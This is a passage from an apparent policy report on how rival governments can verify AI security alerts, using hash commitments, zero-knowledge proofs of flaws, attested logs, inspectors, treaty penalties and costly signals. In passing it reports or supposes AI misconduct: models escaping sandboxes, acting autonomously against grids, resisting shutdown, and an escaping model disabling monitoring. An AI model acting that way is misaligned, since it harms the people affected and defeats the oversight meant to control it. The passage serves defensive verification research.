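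But the statement doesn't say that the two companies found the same weakness. Because they are withholding the dates, outsiders also can't tell whether one company began looking after hearing that the other had found something. The public received a single text that the companies agreed on after consulting the government, not two separate accounts.

The companies also share interests they did not share in April. Both now get credit for an impressive discovery. Axios reported in September that both were aiming for very large stock market listings, and Anthropic has since completed its own. Both want to continue this research, and in the statement they argued against slowing it. These interests give both companies reason to make the discovery sound important and the danger sound manageable. Investors, the two companies and the government all had reason to want calm by Saturday, so their agreement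 that there was no immediate threat deserves less weight than their agreement that the weaknesses exist.

More signatures do not necessarily make a warning more credible. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Companies that sell security or cloud services would profit if customers took the letter seriously, so after the first ten or so signatures, more add almost no credibility. Western intelligence agencies also warned in June that such attacks could be months, not years, away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Their warning is somewhat stronger independent evidence because they had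 no product to sell.

The NSA's support is probably the best public evidence for the December claim. The agency employs many mathematicians who could check the work, and because it breaks codes, it is worse off when everyone moves to stronger ones. The companies' own plans also support the claim. They brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and would be odd if they did not believe the weakness was real. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, notes that the companies expect their critical systems to be ready sooner.

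To a Chinese official, NSA advice to abandon one encryption standard for another could look like an attempt to move rivals onto a standard whose messages it can read. Soghoian recalls that the Snowden disclosures showed the agency slipping back doors into encryption standards, and he asks whether it already knew of the new weaknesses and had been using them. Academic cryptographers publicly developed the post-quantum standards and tried to break them, so China's experts can examine them. But those experts cannot verify the weakness that is supposed to make the move urgent unless the companies find a way to prove it exists without revealing the method.

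### The cases by type of confirmation

Most of these alarms were public statements by companies, and none was a confidential alert between rival states. A company's announcement is also meant for customers, investors and regulators, and any researcher can scrutinize it. An alert through the channel agreed in September might contain more detail, but far fewer people could test it. The American briefing to the NCSC is the nearest equivalent, but it was between close allies. There may also have been private alerts that recipients believed and acted on, leaving no public dispute to study.

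| Alarm | Main public confirmation | What still rests on the word of those who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run espionage campaign, November 2025 | None. Anthropic shared indicators only in private | The scale, Claude's share of the work, and China's role |
| Mythos Preview's software flaws, April 2026 | Independent reproduction, by maintainers who patched some of them | The seriousness of the unpublished flaws, and the danger of a general release |
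| Distillation by Chinese developers, April and September 2026 | A competitor's agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI made similar accusations | The scale, and the Chinese government's awareness |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | The victim's acknowledgement, after a delay of about three months | How the agent came to enter the portal |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | The victim's evidence | The escape from the sandbox, and the absence of human orders |
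| Attack on HAWK, July 2026 | Independent reproduction is possible with the code, and the designers withdrew the scheme | Very little |
| AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship, revealed September 2026 | None beyond CNN's four anonymous sources | Nearly everything, including how close the military came to boarding |
| Undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 | A competitor's agreement, with support from the NSA and the NCSC | Which systems are affected, how badly, and whether the two finds were independent |

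## Checking part of an alert without entering the reporter's systems

The public alarms of 2025 and 2026 were easiest to believe when someone other than the company that raised them could test the claims. A rival state will seldom open its data centres to inspectors, but it can prove some claims without letting them in. The recipient also has to decide what to conclude when no proof arrives.

### What a missing proof implies

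*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them, because the buyer can verify whatever he reports. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

To apply it to alerts, suppose a reporter wants the strongest possible response to an incident. Severity again lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, but now the reporter can prove the exact figure with no downside. If only reporters with a severity above 0.9 sent proof, alerts without proof would average a severity of 0.45. Reporters between 0.45 and 0.9 would then do better by sending proof too, lowering the average for the remaining alerts to about 0.22, and so on down to zero. Smith's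 *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* goes through the same steps with students choosing whether to reveal their grades. A recipient should therefore disbelieve a claim of high severity if the reporter could easily have proved it and did not.

When a laboratory reports its own accident and wants a mild response, the recipient should assume the accident was large if the laboratory could prove it was small but doesn't.

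Unravelling depends on the recipient knowing that the proof exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firms' future earnings. According to Smith, one answer is that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove that he has none. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and appear to know nothing. Smith adds that the same reasoning applies to a manager who has information but cannot credibly convey it. A government whose evidence comes from a spy, or from a model it must keep secret, is in that position.

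Let p be the chance that a reporter has no evidence it can share. Reporters who do have evidence send it if the severity is above some cutoff T. At the cutoff, sending proof and withholding it must lead to the same response, so T equals the average severity of all unproved alerts:

T = (p × ½ + (1 − p) × T²/2) ÷ (p + (1 − p) × T)

The solution is T = √p ÷ (1 + √p).

| Chance that a reporter has no evidence it can share | Severity the recipient should assume without proof | Share of unproved alerts from reporters who chose to withhold proof |
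|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | None are expected |
| 4% | 0.17 | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 20% |

At 25%, a reporter with an incident of severity 0.1 can claim secrecy and get the response appropriate to an incident of severity 0.33. An honest reporter with an incident of severity 0.9 and evidence it truly cannot share gets the same response, which is far too weak. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds this failure throughout the later literature, where unravelling breaks down whenever the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that it has none.

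A new method of proof can therefore help even when nobody uses it. Once governments have a practical way to prove a flaw without revealing it, "our evidence is secret" becomes a less plausible excuse, and p falls.

Reporters may also withhold proof because of its cost. If proof costs a reporter the equivalent of 0.1 in severity, Smith's formula for costly disclosure implies that reporters of hazards with a severity below 0.2 will not provide it. That would do little harm, but Smith notes a common criticism of the formula, that the cost should depend on what the firm discloses. With AI hazards it surely does, because an attacker would learn the most from proof of the worst ones. Smith also describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news may lead another party to act in a way that hurts the firm. In some of the model's equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate values. Reporters might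 similarly prove moderate hazards and leave both the trivial and the gravest ones unproved.

### How often a check has to succeed

A recipient doesn't need to catch every lie. If q is the chance of exposure, G the liar's gain when the lie succeeds and P the penalty when it fails, the liar expects (1 − q) × G − q × P. Lying is unprofitable when this is negative:

q > G ÷ (G + P)

With G = 10 and P = 40, the threshold is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. Several weak checks can reach it together. If five independent checks each have a 5% chance of exposing a lie, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 23%. But five searches of the same logs are not independent if the reporter supplied them, because one good forgery would defeat all five.

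The formula assumes that exposing the lie cancels the gain. If the recipient has already halted a training run for a month, the liar keeps that month's gain even if the lie is exposed later, and the condition becomes q > G ÷ P, or 25% in the example. When the penalty is smaller than the gain, late checking can't deter the lie, even if it always catches it. Speed therefore matters as much as accuracy in comparing the methods that follow.

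### Checks the recipient can run alone

The quickest check is to search for indicators of compromise, the traces an attacker leaves behind. The reporter sends a list of internet addresses, file hashes or odd commands, and the recipient's engineers search their own records for them. This may take hours if the records are in one place and weeks if they are scattered among utilities.

A match is stronger evidence of an intrusion when the trace is rare in clean networks. Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 10% chance of an intrusion, and the trace would appear in 90% of networks an intruder had entered. If the trace also appears in 30% of clean networks, as the address of a large cloud company might, a match raises the probability to 25%. If it appears in only 1% of clean networks, a match raises the probability to 91%. A dishonest reporter can supply traces that any big network will contain.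 The recipient can guard against this by searching for the same traces in networks that nobody thinks are under attack. It has less protection against a reporter that planted rare traces itself.

The recipient can also check an alert by trying to reproduce the fault. The reporter sends the prompts, settings and scoring rule, and the recipient runs them on its own model or on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) gives two reasons to expect this to work: AI systems are similar enough that attackers have exploited the same vulnerability in more than one of them, and a laboratory can share a testing method without disclosing how it made its model perform well. In the early-warning model, alerts are as credible as possible only when the recipient can almost verify them, and reproducing the fault would come close to that.

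A successful test shows that the fault exists in the model the recipient tested, but not that the reporter's model ever failed that way outside a laboratory. An unsuccessful test is harder to interpret, because the recipient's model may be too weak to show the fault, or the fault may be rare. If the fault appears in 5% of runs, twenty runs have a 36% chance of missing it, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. If the fault appears once in a thousand runs, it takes about 3,000. The testing might take from an afternoon to several weeks.

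The reporter can abuse this procedure by hiding malicious code in the test files, or by recommending an open model that it has trained to misbehave. The recipient should run the files on an isolated machine and choose a model that neither side made. It should also consider carefully whether to send back results, since the reporter would learn how capable the recipient's best model is from a list of the tests it passed.

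### Hash commitments

A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a file. Changing one comma changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to make a different file with the same hash. A reporter can publish the hash of a secret document now and the document later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the text is the same.

Anthropic did this with the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. In April 2026 the affected projects had fully patched fewer than 1% of them, so Anthropic could describe very few. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published at least fifteen hashes of vulnerability reports and exploits, including several for Linux and two for attacks on web browsers. They promised to replace each hash with the document once disclosure was complete,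 and no later than 135 days after telling the affected party.

Carlini and colleagues also concede in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the files' contents, which "could be empty". The hashes show only that the company had certain files on a certain date. Fifteen hashes also don't support the larger claim that the model had found thousands of other serious flaws. To support that claim, they offered a sample of 198 reports. Expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic hired the contractors, so a suspicious rival would want to choose both the sample and the reviewers.

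A laboratory could send a hash of its logs and of its first written account along with the alert. It could not then adjust the account to fit what the recipient discovered, because the altered version would not match the hash. Computing the hash takes seconds, but the recipient learns nothing from it until the reporter releases the logs and the account, perhaps months later. The hash therefore doesn't help the recipient decide whether to disconnect a power grid that night, and is useful mainly because it makes a lie more likely to be exposed eventually.

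A dishonest reporter could commit to several contradictory accounts and later open the one that suits it, or never open any. The two sides can prevent this by agreeing in advance to one commitment per alert and a fixed opening date, with a missed date counting against the reporter. If the secret document contains only "yes" or "no", the recipient can hash both words and see which one matches, so an honest reporter should add a long random number before computing the hash.

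### Zero-knowledge proofs of a flaw

With a zero-knowledge proof, the reporter can immediately show that a flaw exists without revealing it. Both sides start from the same public program. A compiler translates the program's operation, step by step, into a large logical circuit that accepts an input only if every step follows the processor's rules and a forbidden event occurs, such as writing outside the memory set aside for a task. The reporter feeds its exploit into the circuit in encrypted form. The recipient learns that the circuit accepted the input but does not see the input.

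The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, has supported this work through its SIEVE programme. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes two early results. A team led by the company Galois took about eight minutes to convince another party of a known flaw in an image tool for the Game Boy Advance. A team from the security company Trail of Bits proved that it could unlock a smart lock without revealing how. The lock used the MSP430, a small processor common in embedded devices, and a desktop computer could verify the team's proofs in 23 to 256 seconds. *Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* describes proofs of exploits for the same processor that work from the finished program a customer would have, rather than its source code.

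*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) covers much larger programs, using a tool that also came out of SIEVE, according to Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth*. Its most demanding case was Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. The flaw let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. In the proof, a server first handles a login and labels the password as belonging to that connection. It then handles a secret request from a different connection. The circuit accepts only if the password leaves through the wrong connection, so the recipient knows that the program does leak data, not just that it might. The proof took about 37 hours and 460 gigabytes of communication.

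Cuéllar and colleagues used only flaws that developers had already fixed, and for one program they had to divide the code by hand before the tool could simplify it. Specialists might need weeks to prepare a proof for a new flaw in a power company's control software. The proofs also reveal a little about the flaws. The one for FFmpeg, a video library, revealed that the error occurs within 76,000 steps, and the one for Heartbleed revealed a limit on the length of the malicious request. The program's name may help an attacker more than either detail, because an attacker with a good bug-finding model might need only to hear that the program contains a serious flaw.

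Such a proof would show that the reporter has an input that makes a given program misbehave in a specific way. It would not show whether an AI model had found or used the flaw, or how much damage an attack would do to a real grid. A reporter could also cheat by proving a flaw in an outdated or doctored copy of the program, so the recipient should supply the copy to be tested. Even if the proof is honest, a government that shows it has a working attack on its rival's grid is threatening the rival as well as warning it.

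A simpler challenge can sometimes be enough. If a laboratory says it can break a digital signature scheme, the recipient can create a new key and ask for a forged signature. A correct forgery confirms the claim in minutes and reveals very little about the method. But this works only for attacks that are practical to carry out. It might not work for the undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, which may weaken the affected standards without making them practical to break.

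### Attested logs

A proof about software covers one program and one input. To learn what a laboratory's own computers did, the recipient needs records from those computers and some assurance that nobody has rewritten them. Hardware attestation provides that assurance. A chip in the computer holds a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read. The chip hashes the software it is running and signs the hash. It also signs each log entry together with the hash of the previous entry, so the hashes no longer match if somebody later deletes or alters an entry.

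Checking the signatures takes seconds, but the equipment takes much longer to install and must be in place before an incident to record it. The signatures prove only that a particular chip produced particular records, so a dishonest laboratory could do the compromising work on older chips that don't sign their records. Each government would also have to trust the other's chip makers, because a manufacturer that kept copies of the secret keys could sign anything.

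Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers how the United States and China might use such records to monitor large training runs. The data needed to check a claim can also reveal other information: a series of attestations may show how often a laboratory starts experiments, and outage records may show how reliable a country's computing base is. The inspected side must also worry about what a rival's future AI systems could infer from data it hands over today. Daley therefore wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning the inspected side can confirm that it revealed only the agreed answer. Researchers have measured and reduced this leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that monitoring of the largest AI systems could be filterable against a hostile state.

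Daley also describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a government to offer less access, which leaves more doubt. In the other country, opponents of an agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and revive the fear of spying. Better data analysis can make this worse, because the tools that detect cheating also extract secrets.

A year earlier, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objected to relying on AI-assisted verification tools that do not yet exist. It also warned against inferring too much from computing power. American officials who saw China stockpiling advanced chips might conclude that it was surging ahead when it was preparing a national cloud service. They could also underestimate a rival that uses less computing power. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials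 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

Attestation for a whole national AI industry is therefore not ready, but a narrower use looks more feasible. If the reporter advises both sides to stop a kind of training and says that it has already stopped, signed records from an agreed list of machines could confirm that those machines are idle. A reporter that sent a false alert to slow a rival would then have to leave those machines idle, though it could continue the training on others.

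### Sending in somebody else

A third party can see evidence that the reporter would never show its rival. The two sides can choose inspectors and agree on a few questions, and the inspectors then examine the raw records and publish only the answers. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage suggests using neutral auditors to confirm claims without passing on all the underlying evidence. He notes that a laboratory could cheat by choosing which model the auditors see, so he proposes an international reward for whistleblowers who expose such tricks.

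Inspectors often have to give coarse answers, such as "serious" or "not serious", because precise ones would reveal too much. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) gives this as one example and, as another, an arrangement in which the sender can block the certifier's report. The inspectors' silence would then be informative for the reason Milgrom gave. If the recipient knows that the inspectors finished their work and the reporter blocked the answer, it should assume the answer was unfavourable to the reporter's story.

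Nuclear agreements provide models for the institution. Wallin and Reddie point to the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which they describe as an independent arbiter that supplies reliable information in a crisis. No comparable body exists for AI. The IAEA also runs a system for urgent notices with more than 1,000 registered users in over 150 countries. The agency's visits to Ukraine in 2022 took days, even with the host's full cooperation. An AI laboratory could delete its logs in that time unless it had already committed to them.

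The number of visits may be as contentious as the choice of inspectors. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that each number reflected how much doubt the government would accept rather than seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which most needed inspections.

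### The grid alert again

In the earlier example, the alert was "An autonomous model has escaped and is attacking power-grid software." The recipient could check considerably more of this claim with the reporter's cooperation than alone.

| Claim | Best available check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Event: an attack | Rare traces in the recipient's own logs, and a test or zero-knowledge proof of the flaw | Who is behind it |
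| Event: an escape | Attested logs, or inspectors at the laboratory | Whether staff staged it, and what unrecorded machines did |
| Cause: the model acts by itself | Attested records of its instructions and outputs | Orders that reached it by another route |
| Severity | Running the exploit against a copy of the control system | How well operators would contain a real attack |
| Reach | Searches for the same traces in several countries | Hidden copies, and countries that don't report |
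| Accident or intent | Orders and approvals hashed before the incident, and interviews with staff | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Response | A trial of the fix, and attestation that the reporter is following its own advice | What the reporter does on machines outside the list |

The first and last rows are the most promising, and intent is the least. One working exploit proves that a flaw exists, and one rare trace is good evidence of an attack. To prove that an escape was an accident, the reporter would have to show that nobody ordered it, and no finite set of records can do that. In the Minsk bomb case, investigators needed an insider's secret recording to establish what officials had intended. Reach falls in between, because each infected network found raises the minimum size of the problem, but a search that finds nothing doesn't establish a maximum.

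The cause of an incident is hard to check because genuine records can still mislead. A laboratory could tell a model to break out of one server and into another, leave that instruction out of the alert, and hand over logs of the break-out with valid signatures. The recipient should ask for every input to the model from the start of the run, including messages from other programs. If the reporter refuses, it may be protecting a trade secret or hiding an instruction, and the recipient can't tell which, as in Dye's model.

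A reporter can also run a model a thousand times and send only the log of the one run in which it resisted shutdown. None of the methods described so far reveals that the reporter left out the other runs.

### Fixing the record before the result

Milgrom considered a version of this problem in which the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N results. The salesman shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer can correct for the selection because he knows N. Milgrom suggested studying the case in which nobody can verify N, but did not analyze it. Rival laboratories usually face that case. In the earlier example of a single failure in twenty runs, a recipient who saw only the failure estimated a 15% probability of a serious flaw, but would have estimated 0.2% from the full record.

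A laboratory can guard against selective reporting by making the number of tests public before anyone knows the results. For each test, it writes a plan that fixes the model version, the prompts, the number of runs and the scoring rule, then publishes the plan's hash in a numbered list. It records each result in a hash chain as it arrives. If the laboratory later sends an alert based on the test, it discloses the plan and the whole chain. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

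The public numbered list is essential because it lets the recipient ask about every plan the laboratory has not opened. Without it, a laboratory could secretly register a hundred plans of twenty runs each on a sound model that fails 5% of the time. It would have about an 80% chance of seeing four or more failures in at least one plan, and it could open that plan and keep quiet about the other ninety-nine.

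The recipient can check a long record by reading a random sample of it. Suppose a laboratory reports 300 failures in 1,000 runs, but only 50 were real and it mislabelled the other 250. If the recipient reads the full transcripts of twenty runs chosen at random, it has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one false label. If only ten of the 1,000 labels were false, the chance would be about 18%, just short of the 20% threshold in the earlier example. But ten false labels would hardly change the reported failure rate, so the laboratory would gain much less from them.

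Registration removes the advantage of picking lucky results, but a laboratory can still choose which test to register. It could try thousands of prompts in private, find the few that make a rival's public model fail, and register only those. The failures would be real and would recur when the recipient repeated the test, but they might not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use. The recipient or a third party should therefore choose some of the prompts after the laboratory has fixed the model version and the scoring rule, which adds perhaps a few days.

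Incidents are harder to cover than tests because a laboratory doesn't know in advance when a model will escape. It could instead publish a hash of its monitoring logs every hour, whether or not anything had happened. If it later reported an escape, it would have to disclose logs that matched the hashes it had published at the time, and leaving out an hour would create a visible gap. But monitoring systems sometimes fail, and an escaping model might switch one off, so the recipient could not always tell whether the laboratory had created a gap on purpose.

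## Penalties for false alerts and responses under doubt

Exposing a false alert deters future ones only if the liar suffers consequences. States have faced this problem before, because several treaties let one government raise an alarm about another.

### Treaty rules against abusive alarms

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The requester must supply the information behind its suspicion and refrain from unfounded requests. The convention's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three quarters of its members must agree that the request is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. If the council doesn't stop the inspection, it goes ahead. Afterwards the council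 reviews whether the requester abused its right and, if so, considers making it pay some of the cost.

These rules are untested. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the convention, and its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member has requested such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The council has therefore never had to decide whether to stop an inspection or charge the state that requested it. Members with suspicions asked instead for ad hoc missions, in Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. The abuse rule may have deterred false requests, although a share of an inspection's cost is a small sum to a government. Or the procedure may have seemed so confrontational that even states with honest suspicions avoided it.

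The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is stricter with accusers. According to the text published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, an inspection request must be based on data from the global monitoring network or on technical information that a state has lawfully gathered itself. The accused state has 72 hours to explain. If the council finds that the accuser abused the procedure, it can suspend the accuser's rights to request inspections and to sit on the council.

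Negotiators argued for a long time over what should happen if the council could not agree, according to *Article IV*, an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' website. An inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it under a "red-light" rule, like the one for chemical weapons, but needs the council's approval under a "green-light" rule. They settled on requiring 30 votes in favour within 96 hours, which makes abuse harder but also lets a reluctant council block an honest request.

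The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. Every state on a specified list must ratify it first, and the United States and China, which are both on the list, have not. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) notes that inspectors have practised their role, but that the procedure for consultation and clarification has received far less attention.

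Washington and Beijing could copy the test-ban treaty's evidence rule more easily than its penalties. They could agree that a government requesting a burdensome response to an alert must include evidence the recipient can test. The treaty's penalties depend on a council of other states to decide what counts as abuse, and a channel between two governments has no such council. Suspending a government's right to send alerts would also harm the government it was meant to protect. When a state loses its right to request nuclear inspections, another state can still request them, but if Beijing stopped accepting American alerts for a year, it would miss the true ones as well.

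The International Health Regulations rely on quick questions instead of penalties. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, according to the amended text published by the Council of the EU. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, Article 10 requires it to ask the government concerned to verify the report, and that government must send a first reply within 24 hours. A similar rule would suit an alert such as "Your model has escaped and is attacking our grid", because it would give the accused side a routine way to answer. The side that sent the alert could accept the same deadline for follow-up questions, which would leave a liar little time to invent consistent details.

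### Fines and the honest reporter

Within its own country, a government can punish false statements. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to make "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. No prosecutor can do the same to a foreign government, and the two sentences that the United States and China published about their channel mention no consequences for a false alert. Even in California, the ban covers what a developer says about its own models, so it would not apply to a false alert about a competitor's model.

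The fine is also small. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A lie might be worth $12 million, roughly what ViroPharma gained from a month without generic competition. Even if exposure cancelled the whole gain, a $1 million fine would deter the lie only if the chance of exposure were above 12 ÷ 13, or 92%. With a $10 million fine, the threshold would be 55%. If the liar kept its gain after exposure, neither fine would deter the lie.

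A serious objection to larger fines is that they also silence honest reporters who are unsure. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argues that the clause gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The legislature anticipated part of this problem and exempted companies' good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) examined incident reporting in nine American industries and found the same tension. A system meant to help people learn from incidents needs voluntary reports, but people hesitate to report to an agency that can fine them. Few systems therefore combine learning with punishment. The aviation regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which has no power over airlines and can promise reporters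 anonymity.

A penalty for every false alert, whatever the reporter's intentions, could suppress honest alerts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest reporter gains 10 if its alert proves true and loses 10 if it proves false. It will keep quiet unless it is at least 50% sure. If the penalty is 90, it will keep quiet unless it is at least 90% sure. But a recipient that can easily take a precaution may want to hear about a hazard that is only 4% likely. To get that alert, it would have to keep the penalty below about 0.4, which is too low to deter a liar.

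One remedy is to punish only dishonesty that the recipient can prove, such as a forged log or an account that does not match the reporter's earlier hash. This protects reporters who make honest mistakes, but makes it less likely that a liar is punished, because intentions are hard to prove, as the Minsk bomb warning showed.

Another remedy is to have reporters state a probability and score it once the truth is known. A common rule sets the penalty at the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the hazard was real and 0 if it wasn't. A reporter that believes a hazard is 30% likely then expects a penalty of 0.21 if it says 30% and 0.57 if it says 90%. The rule should also score silence as if the reporter had stated the recipient's prior of 2%. Silence then has an expected penalty of 0.29, so the honest alert has the lowest expected penalty. The rule fails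 if the truth never comes out, or if exaggerating is worth more to the reporter than the difference in penalties.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A reporter can also voluntarily accept a cost to show that it means what it says. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts such costs into four types by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on later events. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has applied these types to AI policy.

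The table applies them to alerts. A liar and an honest reporter each gain 10 if the recipient believes them. The recipient eventually exposes 30% of lies and wrongly discredits 5% of honest alerts. Inspectors can confirm 60% of honest alerts, and a liar fools them 10% of the time.

| Signal | Example | Expected cost to a liar | Expected cost to an honest reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost of 8, which the reporter pays at once and never recovers | Paying for a joint testing centre | 8 | 8 |
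| Installment costs of 8, which it pays later whatever happens | Accepting years of outside monitoring of its chips | 8, or less if it can stop early | 8 |
| Tied hands, with 40 at stake, which it pays only if the alert is discredited | A president vouches for the alert in public | 12 | 2 |
| Reducible cost of 12, which it pays at once and recovers if inspectors confirm the alert | A deposit held by a third party | 10.8 | 4.8 |

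Sunk costs can distinguish an honest reporter from a determined liar only if the honest reporter gains more from being believed. If being believed is worth 10 to each, both will pay a sunk cost below 10 and neither will pay one above 10. The honest reporter might gain more when a real disaster threatens it too. Patell and Guest (2026) describe the opposite case in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could show that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being trusted until it has that lead, so it will always pay the sunk cost and wait.

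They reach the same conclusion about installment costs, which have a further weakness when the reporter can stop paying them, because the recipient may already have halted its work by then. Quek points out that promises to keep paying need some other commitment to support them.

An honest reporter loses little by staking its leader's word on an alert, and in the table doing so deters the liar. But the deterrence depends on the leader losing 40 if the lie is exposed. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country had benefited. If the leader lost only 10, the liar's expected loss would fall to 3. A state that had gained a decisive lead might also not care what other governments thought of it.

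Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising because they don't depend on anyone's outrage. The deposit in the table is less than a third of what the leader stakes, yet it deters nearly as well, because a liar must get the alert confirmed to recover it, rather than merely avoid exposure. The drawback is that an honest reporter whose evidence must stay secret can expect to lose the whole deposit of 12, and so will not send the alert. Patell and Guest also warn that there might be no deposit large enough to outweigh a decisive lead, and that governments have little experience with such arrangements. Washington and Beijing would have to find someone they both trusted to hold the money.

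Quek tested all four types of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each read about a country that had threatened war over territory and accepted a cost of 0, 2 or 10, then judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. A cost of 10 made the threat more credible for every type, but a cost of 2 did so only if it was reducible. The participants judged threats between unnamed countries, so the result is suggestive at best for officials reading an AI alert.

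A simpler kind of reducible cost needs no deposit. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States evacuated military families from Guantanamo, and Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Both steps cost something immediately and would have been useful only in a war. Quek notes that the hospital report reached Khrushchev shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement. A government that warns of a flaw in grid software can similarly replace that software in its own power stations first. The expense protects its own grid if the flaw is real, but a government that invented the flaw gets nothing for it. The recipient may also be able to see some of this work from outside, since utilities must buy equipment and schedule outages.

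### Matching the pause

If a party that reports an incident wants its rival to pause, the most relevant signal is to pause its own work too, because this reduces what it would gain from a false alert.

Equal pauses may not be enough if the reporter is behind. The follower in the earlier example is four months behind and, while paused, keeps learning at half speed from the leader's published models. To keep the gap at four months, it would have to pause for twelve months while the leader paused for six. Over that year, the leader would do six months of work after resuming, and the follower would learn the equivalent of six months. A follower that offered these terms would be highly credible, but few would offer them, even if the hazard were real.

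The order of the pauses also matters. A liar that offers "We will stop if you stop" loses no time if the rival refuses, but a reporter that stops first loses time whatever the rival does. In the earlier example, a doubtful alert delayed the rival by 1.05 months on average, so a liar that had to pause for one month before sending the alert would lose nearly all of that gain.

A pause causes little delay for a laboratory that has just finished a training run or is waiting for new chips. The recipient should therefore ask what the reporter was about to do, and whether signed records from its machines can confirm that they are idle. Matching also has no effect on a liar with a different aim, such as covering up an attack. If a third laboratory keeps working, two honest rivals may both refuse to stop.

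### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Advocates of the US-China channel often point to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a Union of Concerned Scientists article, Al-Sayed (2026) describes them as secure lines staffed day and night for exchanging notices required by arms control agreements.

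They are attractive as a model mainly because their messages have a fixed format. Al-Sayed thinks that adopting something similar would push governments to settle technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided. A fixed format could also make lies easier to penalise, because a reporter that had to fill in every field could not leave a claim vague and later deny having made it. An AI alert form might have separate fields for what the reporter observed, what it inferred, how likely it thinks the hazard is, what evidence it is attaching, what it has already done, and what it wants from the recipient.

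The nuclear centers fall short as a model because governments own the missiles they report on, while private companies own the most advanced AI. Al-Sayed points out that the organisation that sends a nuclear notice also produced and understands the information in it. With AI, some recent intrusions became public only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that such a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. If a company misled its government, penalties between states would fall on the wrong party unless that government could punish the company, as California can under SB 53.

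The nuclear centers also operate alongside treaties that define what the parties must report, and the parties can check many of the notices by satellite. The centers deliver messages quickly and in a form that both sides understand, but they were never the main reason to believe those messages.

### Choosing a response

However good the rules and signals are, a recipient will often have to act on an alert that it only half believes. It usually has more choices than obeying or ignoring it. Suppose the hazard, if real, would cost the recipient 100. A full pause costs 30 and prevents all of the harm. A cheap precaution, such as installing a patch or tightening access to control systems, costs 2 and prevents half of it. If p is the posterior, the expected losses are:

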